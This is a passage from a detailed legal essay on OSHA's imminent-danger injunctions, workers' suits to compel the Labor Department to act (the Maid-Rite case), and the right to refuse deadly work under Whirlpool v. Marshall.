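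The four-part test also leaves open whether the Secretary must be likely to prove that an imminent danger exists or to win the citation case before the Review Commission. An employer with a good legal defense to the citation, for instance that the standard doesn't apply to its type of crane, would insist on the second reading.

### A trench, hour by hour

Suppose a contractor is laying sewer pipe in an unsupported trench twelve feet deep. OSHA's standards require cave-in protection in trenches five feet or deeper, unless the trench is entirely in stable rock. At 8:00 on a Tuesday morning, a neighbor calls the nearest OSHA office to report that three workers are at the bottom and the edge is cracking. The times in this example are invented and assume the government responds quickly.

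The area director finds a free inspector, who arrives at 9:30. An office with few inspectors might have nobody available until the afternoon or Wednesday. The trench is in a public street, so the inspector can see the workers and the cracks from the sidewalk without a warrant. If the trench were behind a fence, an employer's refusal to let the inspector in could delay the inspection by several hours.

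At 9:45 the inspector tells the foreman to get the workers out. The foreman refuses because the contract requires the road to reopen by 6:00. The inspector phones the area director for permission to post the notice and posts it at 10:15. The inspector tells the crew about the danger and their right to refuse the work, and one of the three workers climbs out.

The area director reaches the regional administrator at 10:45, and they have a lawyer on the phone at 11:15. This could take longer if any of them were in a meeting or on a plane. The lawyer asks how deep the trench is, what the soil is like and exactly what the foreman said, because the petition will have to persuade a judge who has not seen the site. The inspector writes a sworn statement in the car while the lawyer drafts the petition, the certificate about notice and a proposed order. They file everything at 2:30.

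The court assigns the case to a judge who is in the middle of a trial. At 4:00 the judge takes a break, reads the papers and questions the lawyer by phone, then signs a restraining order at 4:30. A more cautious judge might want to hear from the contractor first, which could push the decision to Wednesday. The inspector hands the foreman a copy of the order at 5:00.

Everyone involved acted quickly, but more than seven hours have passed since the inspector first asked the foreman to clear the trench. By now the crew has probably laid the pipe and started filling the trench in. Waiting for the judge took two hours, and the government's own consultations and paperwork took more than four. Ready-made forms and a lawyer on call might therefore have helped, but a court open all night would not have helped much.

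A regional OSHA official told GAO that the agency could usually get an injunction within 24 hours. An order could easily take longer. Even 24 hours would be too late for a trench that is open for one day, but an order that fast would prevent nearly all of the remaining exposure in a trench that will stay open for a month.

### Why most employers comply first

Most foremen would not behave like this one. OSHA inspectors told GAO that employers generally correct imminent dangers quickly, and they have good reasons to. An employer who moves three people out of a trench loses a few hours of work but avoids a court case. OSHA will issue the citation whether or not the employer cooperates.

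An employer who carries on after an inspector's warning also risks a far higher penalty, because it can hardly claim ignorance and OSHA can more easily call the violation willful. If a worker then dies, the employer could face prosecution. Under OSHA's manual, officials considering whether to refer a death to prosecutors should look for signs that the employer knew it was breaking a standard. A posted notice of imminent danger would be very useful evidence of that.

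The Act's criminal penalty for a worker's death does not apply to violations of the general duty clause. An employer whose hazard is not covered by any specific standard therefore faces a weaker threat of prosecution if it refuses, though prosecutors may still be able to charge other crimes such as obstruction.

OSHA does not seem to publish a count of section 13 petitions, but they must be rare compared with the roughly 30,000 inspections it carries out each year. The small number alone does not show that section 13 works well. Petitions may be rare because most employers comply when OSHA threatens to go to court, which would mean the threat is working. But officials might also avoid petitions because they take so much effort, or because short jobs end before the papers are ready.

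### Cases that reached a judge

Some of the petitions that did reach court involved dangers that, unlike the trench, lasted for months or kept coming back. The employers could not end these dangers just by moving people away for an afternoon.

In an early case, *Reich v. Dayton Tire*, Labor Secretary Robert Reich sought an injunction under section 13 after a worker died at the Dayton Tire plant in Oklahoma City. OSHA alleged 107 willful violations of the lockout/tagout standard, which is meant to stop machines from starting up while someone is repairing or cleaning them, the Review Commission (OSHRC) later recounted. The department sent lawyers from its Washington headquarters, and the company hired two private law firms. The opinion, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma, is dated May 19, 1994. A dispute over how a whole factory services its machines gives both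 sides much more to argue about than a dispute over a trench.

In 2019 the Department of Labor went to court over a swimming pool and spa business's building in West Memphis, Arkansas. According to the file in *Department of Labor v. Nu-Way Products Company Inc* (2019), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, broken and displaced support columns had made the walls bulge. The building could have collapsed with employees inside, and loose metal sheets on the roof could have fallen on people working below.

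Lawyers for both sides signed a draft injunction on November 21, and the judge, D.P. Marshall Jr., asked for minor changes the next day. The draft barred employees from the building until the company had repaired the columns and the roof and a registered design professional had confirmed that the structure was safe. It also required the company to post the order where people at risk would see it. The draft let owners and officers who were not employees stay on the property during the repairs, although section 13 would have allowed the judge to keep them out too.

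Marshall planned to lift the injunction and dismiss the case if a report due in late January 2020 showed that all was well. The agreement also let Marshall cancel a hearing set for December 17. If the company had fought the petition and the judge had issued no restraining order in the meantime, employees could have kept entering the building for almost four more weeks. OSHA had inspected the same address on May 6 that year, but that inspection may not have led to the petition.

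ALJ Home Improvement, a roofing contractor in Rockland County, New York, posed a harder problem because its hazard moved from house to house. One of its workers died in a fall in 2019. OSHA inspected its work at a condominium complex from May 11 to 13, 2021, and found nine willful violations, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Department of Labor Cites New York Roofing Contractor again* (2021). Roofers were exposed to falls of 18 to 20 feet, and the company faced $244,000 in new penalties. Another worker died in a fall in 2022.

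The company and its owner, Jose Lema, settled the 2021 citations in May 2023. Federal prosecutors charged Lema in July over the 2022 death. On September 26, the department petitioned the federal court in White Plains to restrain imminent danger, Westfair Online reported. Lema agreed to the injunction, and the court entered it about four weeks later. According to OSHA, the court found that letting employees work on roofs without fall protection exposed them to imminent danger.

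The ALJ injunction applied to all of the company's worksites, according to Insurance Journal (2023). An order covering one address would have been useless once the crew moved on. The company had to provide fall protection and make sure workers used it, tell OSHA about future jobs, train its supervisors and employees, and hire a safety consultant to inspect its sites. Most of these duties came from the May settlement. The injunction added the threat of contempt, so the department could take a breach straight to a federal judge.

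The court issued the injunction four weeks after the petition, but the two sides had already settled, so the case is weak evidence of how fast a court can act. More than two years passed between the 2021 inspections and the petition, and the second worker died during that time. Section 13 would have let the department seek an order as soon as it could show that the company's roofing practices were an imminent danger.

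## When workers sue to make the Labor Department act

The roofers at ALJ Home Improvement could not have asked a judge for that injunction themselves. Under section 13, a district court can act only "upon petition of the Secretary" of Labor. Most of the argument in 1970 was about officials who might be too quick to close a business, but section 13(d) deals with the opposite problem, a department that will not go to court when it should.

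### What section 13(d) allows

If the Secretary "arbitrarily or capriciously fails to seek relief", any employee who may be injured as a result, or the employees' representative, can sue the Secretary in federal district court. They can ask for a writ of mandamus, a court order that commands a government official to carry out a duty, which here is to petition for an order against the employer. They can also ask for "such further relief as may be appropriate".

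"Arbitrarily or capriciously," a common test in American administrative law, roughly means without a reasoned basis. A judge who applies it asks only whether OSHA's decision was reasonable, not whether it was the best one.

The worker sues the Labor Department rather than the employer, so the remedy is indirect. If OSHA knew about the crane with the fraying cable and decided to leave it alone, a worker would first have to persuade a judge that OSHA had no reasonable basis for that decision. The judge would then order the department to file a petition, and government lawyers who had not wanted the case would have to argue it. A judge would still have to decide whether to stop the crane, so the worker could win the suit against the department and the crane could keep running.

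Even so, this right is unusual. Courts normally let an agency decide whether to enforce the law against someone, a principle the Supreme Court set out in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). The D.C. Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, applied it to OSHA in refusing to make the agency enforce an emergency COVID-19 standard for health care. In an ordinary case, workers can request an inspection and dispute the deadline for correcting a hazard, but they cannot contest a decision not to issue a citation. They can try to make OSHA act through section 13(d) only when the danger is imminent, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2023), a pro-business legal group, explains.

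For almost fifty years nobody seems to have sued under section 13(d), though courts occasionally mentioned it in other cases. In 2020 a federal court in Missouri dismissed a suit by workers against the meat company Smithfield over COVID-19, and pointed out that section 13(d) was available if OSHA failed to act quickly. Workers at another meat plant sued under the provision that same year.

### The complaint from the Maid-Rite plant

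Maid-Rite Specialty Foods makes frozen meat portions for schools, nursing homes and military bases at a plant in Dunmore, Pennsylvania. COVID-19 spread among its workers in the spring of 2020. One of them complained to OSHA in early April, and the company replied on April 15 with a list of precautions that included masks, staggered breaks and temperature checks.

On May 19, three other workers sent OSHA a written complaint through Justice at Work, a nonprofit legal group. They reported inadequate masks, no distancing, too few chances to wash their hands, and incentives to come to work sick. They called it an "imminent danger complaint" and asked OSHA to investigate immediately.

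Susan Giguere, an assistant director of the local OSHA office, later testified that the agency decides for itself whether a complaint involves an imminent danger, and that when one does, it usually inspects within a day. Her office classified this complaint as "non-formal", so it began by exchanging documents with the company. On May 21 it gave Maid-Rite a week to respond.

The workers' representatives contacted OSHA again on May 27, June 2 and June 29. OSHA opened a formal inspection on June 2, but its inspector did not visit the plant until July 9, 51 days after the complaint. OSHA told Maid-Rite about the visit a day ahead, which it said was necessary to protect its staff from the virus. The workers' lawyers asked how one visit could be dangerous enough to justify advance notice when working there every day was not an imminent danger.

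The inspector found many workstations only two to three feet apart, with no barriers between them, according to Justice at Work's *Opening Brief of Appellants* (2022). But she and two managers concluded there was no imminent danger. Mark Stelmack, who ran the local office, pointed to the company's precautions and the lack of any reported case for more than a month.

That conclusion is easier to defend than the delay. By July, a reasonable inspector could have doubted that anyone was likely to die or fall seriously ill before ordinary enforcement could fix the problem. The case for an emergency was stronger in May. The company's last reported infection was on May 14, five days before the complaint, so an inspector who went immediately would have arrived just after an outbreak, or perhaps during one.

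### The department's defense and the first ruling

The workers sued on July 22, 2020, under the name Jane Doe. Judge Malachy Mannion held a hearing nine days later, and much of what is known about OSHA's handling of the complaint comes from that day's testimony.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2020) argued that section 13(d) applies only when an inspector has found an imminent danger and recommended going to court, and the Secretary has then arbitrarily or capriciously rejected the recommendation. No inspector had made a recommendation about Maid-Rite, so on this reading there was no decision for a judge to review.

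The department mainly argued that judges should not replace inspectors' judgment with their own. Inspectors have special training, and they and their supervisors can draw on hundreds of workplace visits. The department also predicted an "avalanche" of cases if workers could sue whenever they disagreed with an inspector, which would let private litigants decide where OSHA used its scarce resources. This worry is fair because OSHA has so few inspectors, and each emergency suit could take some of them away from other workplaces to testify.

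The department added that the workers' request was extraordinary, since the Secretary knew of only three section 13 petitions in the Act's fifty years. The Dayton Tire and Nu-Way cases were presumably two of them. But the small number also supports the workers' side, because a way to challenge the department's refusals matters more if it almost never goes to court.

On March 30, 2021, Judge Mannion of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania dismissed *Jane Does I, II, III, et al. v. Eugene Scalia*. He admitted that section 13(d), read alone, would seem to let workers sue whenever they feel they face an imminent danger. But he thought the rest of section 13 weighed against that reading, because it describes a process that starts with an inspector's finding. He also relied on a 1977 appeals court opinion that described the right to sue as a remedy when the Secretary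 fails to seek relief "requested by the OSHA inspector". That case was about a worker who had refused to work, so the appeals court did not need to decide who could sue under section 13(d).

Mannion had "serious concerns" about whether OSHA was doing its duty, given how long it took to respond and to visit the plant. He agreed that workers had "no apparent remedy" if an inspector wrongly found no imminent danger or took too long to find one, and said that only Congress could provide a remedy.

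Mannion did not decide whether the plant was dangerous or whether OSHA had acted unreasonably. The workers would have had trouble proving either point, because their lawyers called no witnesses at the hearing and he struck the statements they filed afterward, including one from an epidemiologist.

### An agency that never finds an imminent danger

On appeal, the workers argued that Mannion's reading let OSHA block the remedy by never finding an imminent danger. Under that reading, workers could sue under Section 13(d) if the Secretary overruled an inspector who had found an imminent danger, but not if the inspector had mistakenly found none.

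Several former officials supported them, including former OSHA heads David Michaels and Charles Jeffress. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae, Former Senior Officials* (2022) explained that the Secretary of Labor rarely if ever takes part in these decisions personally. They argued that "the Secretary" in section 13(d) means anyone who makes the final decision on the Secretary's behalf, including an inspector whose finding of no danger ends the case.

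The brief gives the hypothetical example of a tired, badly trained inspector who sees a deadly chemical spill, finds nothing urgent and gets a supervisor to close the file. In another hypothetical, senior officials informally tell inspectors never to treat a certain kind of hazard as an imminent danger. In both cases the workers would have no recommendation to cite, so under Mannion's reading they could not sue.

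The workers said something like the second example had happened to them. According to their lawyers, Stelmack testified to an unwritten rule that a lack of masks or distancing could never be an imminent danger. But Stelmack and Giguere also testified that the office had no blanket policy on COVID-19 complaints, and Judge Mannion, who heard them both, found that credible. The two accounts may be compatible, because an office could have a rule about masks and distancing without having one for every COVID-19 complaint. Still, the judge's finding deserves more weight than a summary by one side's lawyers.

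Even workers with an inspector's recommendation could struggle under Mannion's reading. They would have to show why senior officials rejected it, and the department has successfully argued in another case that its internal documents about whether to sue are privileged.

In response to fears that many workers would sue, the former officials pointed out that hardly any had done so in fifty years. This is only moderately reassuring, because a win for the Maid-Rite workers could have encouraged others. Their better answer was that a worker would have to prove both that the danger was real and that the department's failure to act was arbitrary or capricious. Weak cases would fail that test, though OSHA would still have to spend time defending against them.

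### What the Third Circuit decided

By the time the appeal reached the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, the department had abandoned the argument that won the first case and accepted that workers could sue even if no inspector's recommendation had been rejected. It relied instead on the fact that the Maid-Rite case was over. On December 2, 2020, while Mannion was still considering the suit, OSHA had announced that it would not issue a citation, although it told the company that the lack of distancing in production areas put workers at risk. A regional official upheld the decision on January 12, 2021, and called it final.

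In *Doe I v. Eugene Scalia* (January 31, 2023), the Third Circuit held that a court must dismiss a section 13(d) claim once the department has completed its enforcement proceedings. No federal appeals court had ruled on the question before.

Since a section 13 injunction lasts only until the enforcement proceeding ends, the Secretary cannot seek one afterward. Both sides accepted this. The court reasoned that the Secretary cannot "fail" to seek something the Secretary has no power to seek, so the workers' right to sue must end when the proceeding does.

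The workers replied that they could still get "further relief", such as a new inspection. They argued that the word "and" before that phrase made it a separate remedy, which did not depend on what OSHA could still do. The judges instead read "further relief" as an addition to the injunction, and thought Congress would not have used such a vague phrase to create a broad right to challenge OSHA.

This is a sensible reading of the text, but it meant that OSHA's decision that nothing was wrong ended the workers' chance to challenge its inaction. The court acknowledged that its reading left the remedy available "in only limited circumstances" and said Congress intended this.

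In a footnote, the judges said they did not have to decide whether workers need an inspector's recommendation before they sue, but they called the department's decision to stop arguing that workers do "a wise one". The comment strongly suggests that the judges doubted the argument, but it does not bind other courts, and a future Secretary could try the argument again. The court also did not decide whether the plant was an imminent danger or whether OSHA had acted arbitrarily.

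### What the remedy is worth now

Timing is the biggest obstacle for workers who want to use section 13(d) after this ruling. OSHA can close a case without a citation at any point in the six months it has to issue one, and workers then lose the right to sue. Mannion took eight months to rule on whether the Maid-Rite suit could go ahead. Nothing suggests that OSHA closed its investigation to escape the suit, but the Third Circuit did not explain what would stop an agency from doing so.

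A new complaint about the same hazard might give workers another chance to sue, but only if OSHA opens a new case. One of the Maid-Rite workers filed a second imminent danger complaint while the suit was pending, and OSHA again declined to cite the company. If OSHA rejected a complaint without investigating, it might argue that no proceeding was ever pending, so the worker could never sue.

The remedy should last longest when an employer contests an OSHA citation, because the proceeding stays open while the Review Commission hears the case. In 2021 the commission's judges aimed to finish most cases within 17 months. If OSHA had cited the crane's owner but refused to seek an injunction, a worker could have had more than a year to sue. Oddly, workers get more time when OSHA agrees that the employer broke the law than when it wrongly decides that nothing is the matter.

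Workers would also have to sue quickly and bring witnesses to the first hearing. The Maid-Rite hearing shows that a judge can question OSHA officials under oath within days, which may put some pressure on the agency even if the suit later fails. But for people in a trench that will be filled in by evening, a suit against the Secretary would take too long. Mannion reminded the Maid-Rite workers that they had a limited right to refuse the work, one protection that did not depend on OSHA going to court.

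## Whirlpool v. Marshall and the right to refuse deadly work

That limited right comes from a Labor Department regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2) (the refusal rule). The OSH Act contains no explicit right to refuse work, and in the 1970s several federal judges held that the department had no authority to create one. The Supreme Court settled the question in 1980 in a case about a wire screen in an Ohio appliance factory.

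### A death in Marion, Ohio

At Whirlpool's plant in Marion, miles of overhead conveyor carried appliance parts, which sometimes fell off. To protect the people below, the company hung a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. Judge Don Young wrote in *Usery v. Whirlpool Corp* (1976) that the screen's area was 295,800 square feet, about 36 percent of the plant's floor.

Maintenance workers spent several hours a week up there, removing fallen parts and changing the paper that caught dripping grease. They could usually stand on the iron frames that held the mesh, but sometimes had to step on the mesh itself. Several had fallen partway through it, and one had fallen all the way to the floor and survived. Workers complained to their foremen. In 1973 the company began installing heavier wire and told workers to step only on the frames.

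On June 28, 1974, maintenance worker George Cowgill fell through a section that still had the old mesh. He landed in a parts box and died a few hours later. Whirlpool made some repairs and banned maintenance workers from stepping on the mesh or the frames. Workers instead had to stand on mobile platforms and reach for the parts with hooks, which was more awkward.

Two of Cowgill's coworkers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, still thought the screen was unsafe. On July 7 they told the maintenance superintendent, who disagreed but let them inspect it with their foreman and point out the bad spots. They were not satisfied with the company's response, and on July 9 they asked the plant's safety director for the name and number of someone at OSHA. The director told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, but gave them the number.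 Deemer called OSHA that day.

The next night, July 10, the two men reported for a shift at 10:45. Their foreman walked on some of the frames himself, then told them to clean a section of old screen, except for three areas he thought were too poorly supported to walk on. The order apparently broke the company's new ban. Deemer and Cornwell refused. The personnel office sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift, and the company put written reprimands in their files. Both men returned to work the next day.

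OSHA had investigated Cowgill's death and cited Whirlpool under the general duty clause. It called for immediate correction and proposed a $600 penalty. This was close to the average fine for a serious violation between July 1972 and December 1974, which was $618.66 according to a note in the Washington University Law Quarterly, *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970* (1979).

Whirlpool contested the citation, which suspended the deadline for fixing the screen. The Review Commission upheld the citation nearly five years after the accident, then gave the company another six months to correct the hazard. Whirlpool appealed again, and that appeal was still pending when the Supreme Court decided the refusal case.

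Deemer and Cornwell refused to go onto the screen twelve days after Cowgill's death. Whirlpool was replacing the mesh on its own schedule, but Young found that only about a third had been replaced by then. If the two men had waited for a citation to force the company to finish, they would have waited until at least 1979.

### What the refusal rule requires

Section 11(c) of the Act forbids employers to punish workers for filing a complaint, testifying, or exercising "any right afforded by this Act". In 1973 the Labor Department issued a regulation explaining what those rights include. Under the regulation, workers generally have no right to walk off the job because conditions may be unsafe. They should tell the employer and, if that fails, ask OSHA for an inspection. An employer can ordinarily discipline a worker who refuses to work instead.

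The refusal rule is an exception for a worker who must choose between an assigned task and the risk of death or serious injury. The worker has to meet all of these conditions:

- The worker refuses in good faith, because of the danger and not for some other reason.
- The worker has no reasonable alternative.
- A reasonable person in the same position would conclude that there is a real danger of death or serious injury.
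- A reasonable person would also conclude that there is too little time to remove the danger through OSHA's regular enforcement.
- Where possible, the worker has asked the employer to correct the danger, and the employer has not done so.

An employer cannot lawfully punish a worker who meets these requirements for refusing the work. This holds even if the danger turns out not to be real, as long as the worker's fear was reasonable.

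Whirlpool disputed Deemer and Cornwell's good faith, trying to prove at trial that they had walked off because they wanted higher pay for working on the screen. Young did not believe this, partly because the foreman had not let them use the safer method developed after Cowgill's death. Young also found that the danger was real, since a man had just died from it.

The condition about time was probably the hardest to meet, because Deemer had spoken to OSHA the day before and a judge might have asked why the men had not requested an emergency inspection then. The record shows only that the conversation concerned the screen. The foreman gave the order late at night and expected them to start immediately, when they had little hope of getting an inspector to the plant. Young found that they had no reasonable alternative, and an appeals court agreed. Whirlpool did not ask the Supreme Court to review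 that finding, so the Court never decided whether the rule covered Deemer and Cornwell.

The rule seems to cover fewer hazards than section 13 does. A pipe layer who climbs out of the cracking trench after the foreman refuses to clear it would probably meet every condition. A worker who refuses to stand under the crane with the fraying cable would have more trouble. The cable should hold this week, so the employer could say there was time to call an inspector, even if the hazard is serious enough for a judge to stop the crane.

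The refusal rule also does not protect workers who refuse to follow valid safety rules. Under a companion regulation, OSHA treats them as exercising no right under the Act. A roofer who will not wear a harness, for example, can't use the refusal rule as a defense.

### How the lower courts split

Young found that Deemer and Cornwell had met the rule's conditions but ruled against them because he thought the rule was invalid. In his view, Congress had "squarely faced the issue" in 1970 and decided that workers should not be able to leave a dangerous job. It had rejected a clause about workers walking off the job with pay and refused to let inspectors close a plant without a judge's order, so he thought it could hardly have wanted workers to stop work on their own.

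Later that year, another federal trial judge, Philip Pratt, disagreed and upheld the rule. The case concerned Sammie Dedman, whom the manufacturer Babcock and Wilcox had fired in 1973 for refusing work he considered very dangerous. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1976), Pratt saw "a vast amount of difference" between shutting down a plant and letting a few workers refuse one assignment.

Pratt also accepted the Labor Department's argument that it could not get a court order in minutes, and rarely in hours, which contradicted Daniels's 1970 prediction. The department had a reason to stress delay, because it was defending a rule that applies only when regular enforcement is too slow, but it was also the agency that had to obtain these orders.

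The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, struck the rule down in November 1977. The case concerned Jimmy Simpson, an ironworker who was allegedly connecting steel beams 150 feet above the ground when the wind rose. He and the rest of the crew came down, and the foreman ordered them back up. Simpson refused, and the company fired him. No court had tested this account, because the trial judge had dismissed the case at the start.

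Judge Charles Clark, writing for the majority in *Marshall v. Daniel Construction Company Inc* (1977), counted four separate judgments that the Act requires before anyone can stop an employer's operations: two by the Secretary, one by an inspector, one by a judge and none by the worker. Clark thought the refusal rule would let a worker make the determination that Congress had "deliberately" kept from inspectors.

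Judge John Minor Wisdom dissented. He wrote that under the majority's reading, until a court issued an injunction, Simpson would have had to stay on the steel or lose the job, however strong the wind became. Wisdom thought the department had filled a dangerous gap in the Act.

In February 1979 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, agreed with Wisdom and revived the Whirlpool case. In *Marshall v. Whirlpool Corporation*, Judge Damon Keith (1979) tested the opposing view on three hypothetical workers. The first leaves a deadly hazard to telephone OSHA, and the employer can't lawfully fire that worker. The second phones OSHA but won't return to the hazard until the inspector arrives. The third has no phone or car and steps away from the danger, planning to find an inspector later. Without the refusal rule, the employer apparently can fire both the second and the third.

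Keith called these results absurd because a worker's protection would depend on knowing to look for an inspector immediately. The examples are sound only if the Act protects a worker who leaves to call OSHA. Clark had come close to saying that it does, noting that Simpson's complaint did not allege that he had left for that purpose.

The Supreme Court took the case because the appeals courts disagreed. It listed the Tenth Circuit's 1978 decision in *Marshall v. Certified Welding Corp.* alongside the Fifth Circuit's. The Washington University note, however, describes the Tenth Circuit's decision as resting on other grounds and counts only the Fifth and Sixth Circuits as having ruled on the regulation. Even by that count the courts were split, and an ironworker in Georgia lacked a right that a maintenance worker in Ohio had.

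### The unanimous opinion

On February 26, 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule in an opinion by Justice Potter Stewart. He agreed with the employers that the Act gives workers no general right to walk off the job. Congress expected most employers to remove an imminent danger once an inspector told them about it, and courts to deal quickly with the few who would not.

But Stewart thought this arrangement would sometimes fail, because an employer might order someone into deadly conditions with no time to get help from the employer or OSHA. The Act did not specify whether such a worker was limited to the listed remedies. The Secretary had used a general power to make rules to address this, so the Court asked only whether the Secretary's rule was reasonable.

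The Act's silence alone was weak support for a right to refuse. The Act lists workers' rights in some detail, including the rights to request an inspection and to sue the Secretary, and judges often infer from such a list that Congress deliberately omitted other rights. Stewart needed some positive reason to think that a right to refuse belonged in the Act.

Stewart relied on the Act's purpose. Congress wanted to prevent deaths, and the Act "does not wait for an employee to die" before the government can intervene. Stewart reasoned that it would be strange to read such a law as forbidding workers to step away from a danger when they have no other reasonable choice.

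Stewart also relied on the general duty clause, reasoning that inspectors can't be in every workplace around the clock and that a right to refuse helps workers get the protection the clause requires. In this case, OSHA had cited Whirlpool under the clause, but the citation did not protect the men whom the foreman sent onto the screen that July.

In a footnote, the Court drew support from the 1977 mine safety law, which protects miners from retaliation in words similar to the OSH Act's. The Senate committee behind the mining law said it meant to protect miners who refuse unsafe work. Keith had given this more weight, because Senators Williams and Javits, who both helped shape the OSH Act, had endorsed the miners' right on the Senate floor. This is only modest evidence because, as Keith admitted, a different Congress had passed the OSH Act. Mine inspectors also had the shutdown power that OSHA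 inspectors lack, so the mining law does not show what Congress would have given other workers.

### What "strike with pay" would have allowed

Whirlpool relied mainly on the legislative history of the 1970 Act, starting with the clause in the Daniels bill that opponents called "strike with pay". The clause was narrower than its nickname suggests. Workers or employers could ask the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare whether a substance in the workplace was potentially toxic at the levels found there. If the department found that it was, the employer had 60 days to act. After that, the employer could not expose workers to those levels without warning them of the hazards and giving them protective equipment. If it did, workers could stay away from the substance without losing pay.

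According to the House committee's report, an employer could assign the workers other work in the meantime, so the clause did not guarantee them paid time off. Daniels nevertheless said he would drop it because so many people had misunderstood it, and he proposed giving workers a right to request an immediate inspection instead. The Senate's bill, which never had a "strike with pay" clause, already contained that inspection right.

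Whirlpool argued that Congress, fearing workers would walk out to harass their employers, had given them the right to call an inspector instead of the right to leave. Stewart answered that the rejected clause had nothing to do with emergencies. It would have taken effect only 60 days after a finding of toxicity, and the Secretary would presumably have gone to court long before then if the substance were an immediate threat to life.

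Justice Stewart also thought that Congress's real objection was to paying workers who left dangerous work. Members who discussed leaving such work almost always discussed wages too. Federal labor law already let workers strike over safety in some circumstances, as a House member mentioned in debate in 1970. The refusal rule does not require employers to pay workers who refuse to perform a task.

The point about emergencies is hard to dispute, but the point about pay is less secure. *The Right of an Employee under OSHA to Refuse to Work* (Fluegel, 1979), a Minnesota Law Review article defending the rule, quotes Representative Michel to show that Congress was worried about pay. But in that passage Michel warned that unions would use the bill to ignore the no-strike promises in their contracts, and that "red hot" members would walk out even against their leaders' wishes. He did not mention wages,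 so some opponents evidently objected to the walkouts as well as to the pay.

Senator Williams's explanation can also support either side. He told the Senate that his committee had avoided "endless disputes" over whether workers could walk off with full pay by letting them request an inspection instead. Clark stressed that Williams was describing a substitute for walking off, while Keith stressed the words "with full pay". The safest conclusion is that Congress did not consider unpaid refusals in an emergency. That was roughly enough for Stewart, who had to show only that Congress had not forbidden the rule.

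Stewart explained that an employer "discriminates" when it treats a worker less favorably than others in a similar position. The reprimands clearly met that definition, but the Court left the trial court to decide whether Deemer and Cornwell should get their six hours' pay.

### Whether workers got what Congress denied inspectors

Whirlpool's other, more serious historical argument was that the refusal rule gave workers the shutdown power Congress had denied to Labor Department officials, even though workers were less expert and less objective.

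Stewart replied that opponents of the shutdown clauses were worried about the power of federal officials, and the refusal rule gives officials no power. Workers who use it cannot order the employer to fix the hazard or clear others out of the workplace, and they risk losing their jobs if a court later finds that they acted unreasonably. He concluded that the rule "does not remotely resemble" what Congress had rejected.

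This answer responds well to the fear that a shutdown power would draw the government into labor disputes. The House committee's minority, which opposed the power, had described a strike at a Texas jet fuel refinery that managers kept running. The union complained to the Secretary of Labor that the refinery was unsafe without a full crew and asked for an official finding against it. Strikers could have used a shutdown order to close the refinery. The refusal rule would not have helped them, because they had already left and the managers inside were willing to work.

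The same reasoning also answers the constitutional objection. Some members of Congress thought that closing a plant without a hearing would deprive the owner of due process. Due process restricts the government, so a worker who steps off a screen doesn't violate it.

The answer is weaker on the cost to the business. Clark worried that refusals could "disrupt or cripple" an employer, and an idle plant loses the same money whether an official or a crew stopped the work. Simpson's whole crew came down from the steel. The note *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970* argued in response that only endangered workers can refuse, and that they can refuse only the dangerous task. It acknowledged that a refusal might sometimes close a whole plant but predicted, without giving figures, that this would be rare and brief.

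Even so, Clark overstated the case by equating a refusal with an inspector's order. An order would have kept everyone out of the danger area. But when one worker refuses to stay in a trench, the others may remain, and the employer can try to find someone else to do the job.

Fluegel also points out that under the shutdown clauses, an official's finding would have settled whether the workers could leave, however many of them were actually in danger. The refusal rule instead makes each worker's protection depend on whether that worker's own fear was reasonable.

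Workers also have more to lose from a false alarm than an inspector would. An inspector who closes a plant by mistake still draws a salary, but workers who refuse by mistake may lose the day's pay and then the job. The employer can punish them first and argue about it later. According to Keith, they must then prove to a federal judge that they acted in good faith, had a reasonable fear, and had neither an alternative nor enough time. The risk discourages false alarms, but it must also discourage some people from refusing work that could kill them.

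So the rule lets workers protect themselves, sometimes at considerable cost to the employer, but it doesn't let them close a workplace, a power Congress denied to inspectors. Stewart's defense of the rule depends on those limits, because a refusal that bound the employer or protected the rest of the crew would have looked much more like the clauses Congress rejected. Those limits also make the rule a poor replacement for a shutdown order.

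### The rule after Loper Bright

The Supreme Court upheld the rule partly out of deference to the Labor Department. It cited *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), under which judges give an agency's view as much weight as its reasoning and consistency deserve. But Stewart described a more generous test, under which the rule would stand as long as it was "a reasoned and supportable interpretation" of the Act. The lower courts that upheld the rule also deferred to the department. Keith and Pratt both said that the department's reading did not have to be the only reasonable one, or even the one they would have chosen.

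Judges are no longer supposed to approach a statute that way. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), the best-known case requiring courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best, though they may still learn from the agency's view, as *Skidmore* describes.

A company challenging the refusal rule for the first time today would therefore have a better chance than Whirlpool had. It could argue that a detailed list of rights is best read as complete. The government would point to the Act's purpose, and could add that the department adopted its view within about two years of the Act's taking effect and has kept it since. *Loper Bright* treats an early and consistent interpretation as especially useful.

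The rule is not new, however, and lower courts must follow *Whirlpool* unless the Supreme Court overrules it. In *Loper Bright*, the Court said that it was not calling into question earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*, and that such reliance alone did not justify overruling them. *Whirlpool* came four years before *Chevron*, so the statement does not literally cover it, but the same respect for precedent should apply. *Whirlpool* was also unanimous and rested on the Act's purpose and history as well as on deference.

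The department had labeled the regulation "interpretative", a category that agencies can issue without first inviting public comment. Whirlpool did not challenge the label, and the Court accepted it without deciding whether it was correct, so a future challenger could still raise this procedural objection.

*Loper Bright* probably matters more for any attempt to expand the rule. If the Labor Department decided that workers could refuse even when they had time to call an inspector, or that employers always had to pay them for the hours they refused to work, *Whirlpool* would not protect those changes. A judge would have to decide whether the Act itself supports them. Much of Stewart's opinion would help the employer, because he defended the rule by stressing that it rarely applies and does not guarantee pay.

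## What the right to refuse protects in practice

A worker who relies on the refusal rule has to decide on the spot whether five legal conditions are met. If the employer punishes the worker, a government investigator reviews that decision months later, and only the Secretary of Labor can take the case to court.

### Refusing the task

Suppose a foreman tells a pipe layer to climb into a twelve-foot trench that has no supports, and no inspector has visited. The rule protects a refusal only if the pipe layer honestly and reasonably fears death or serious injury.

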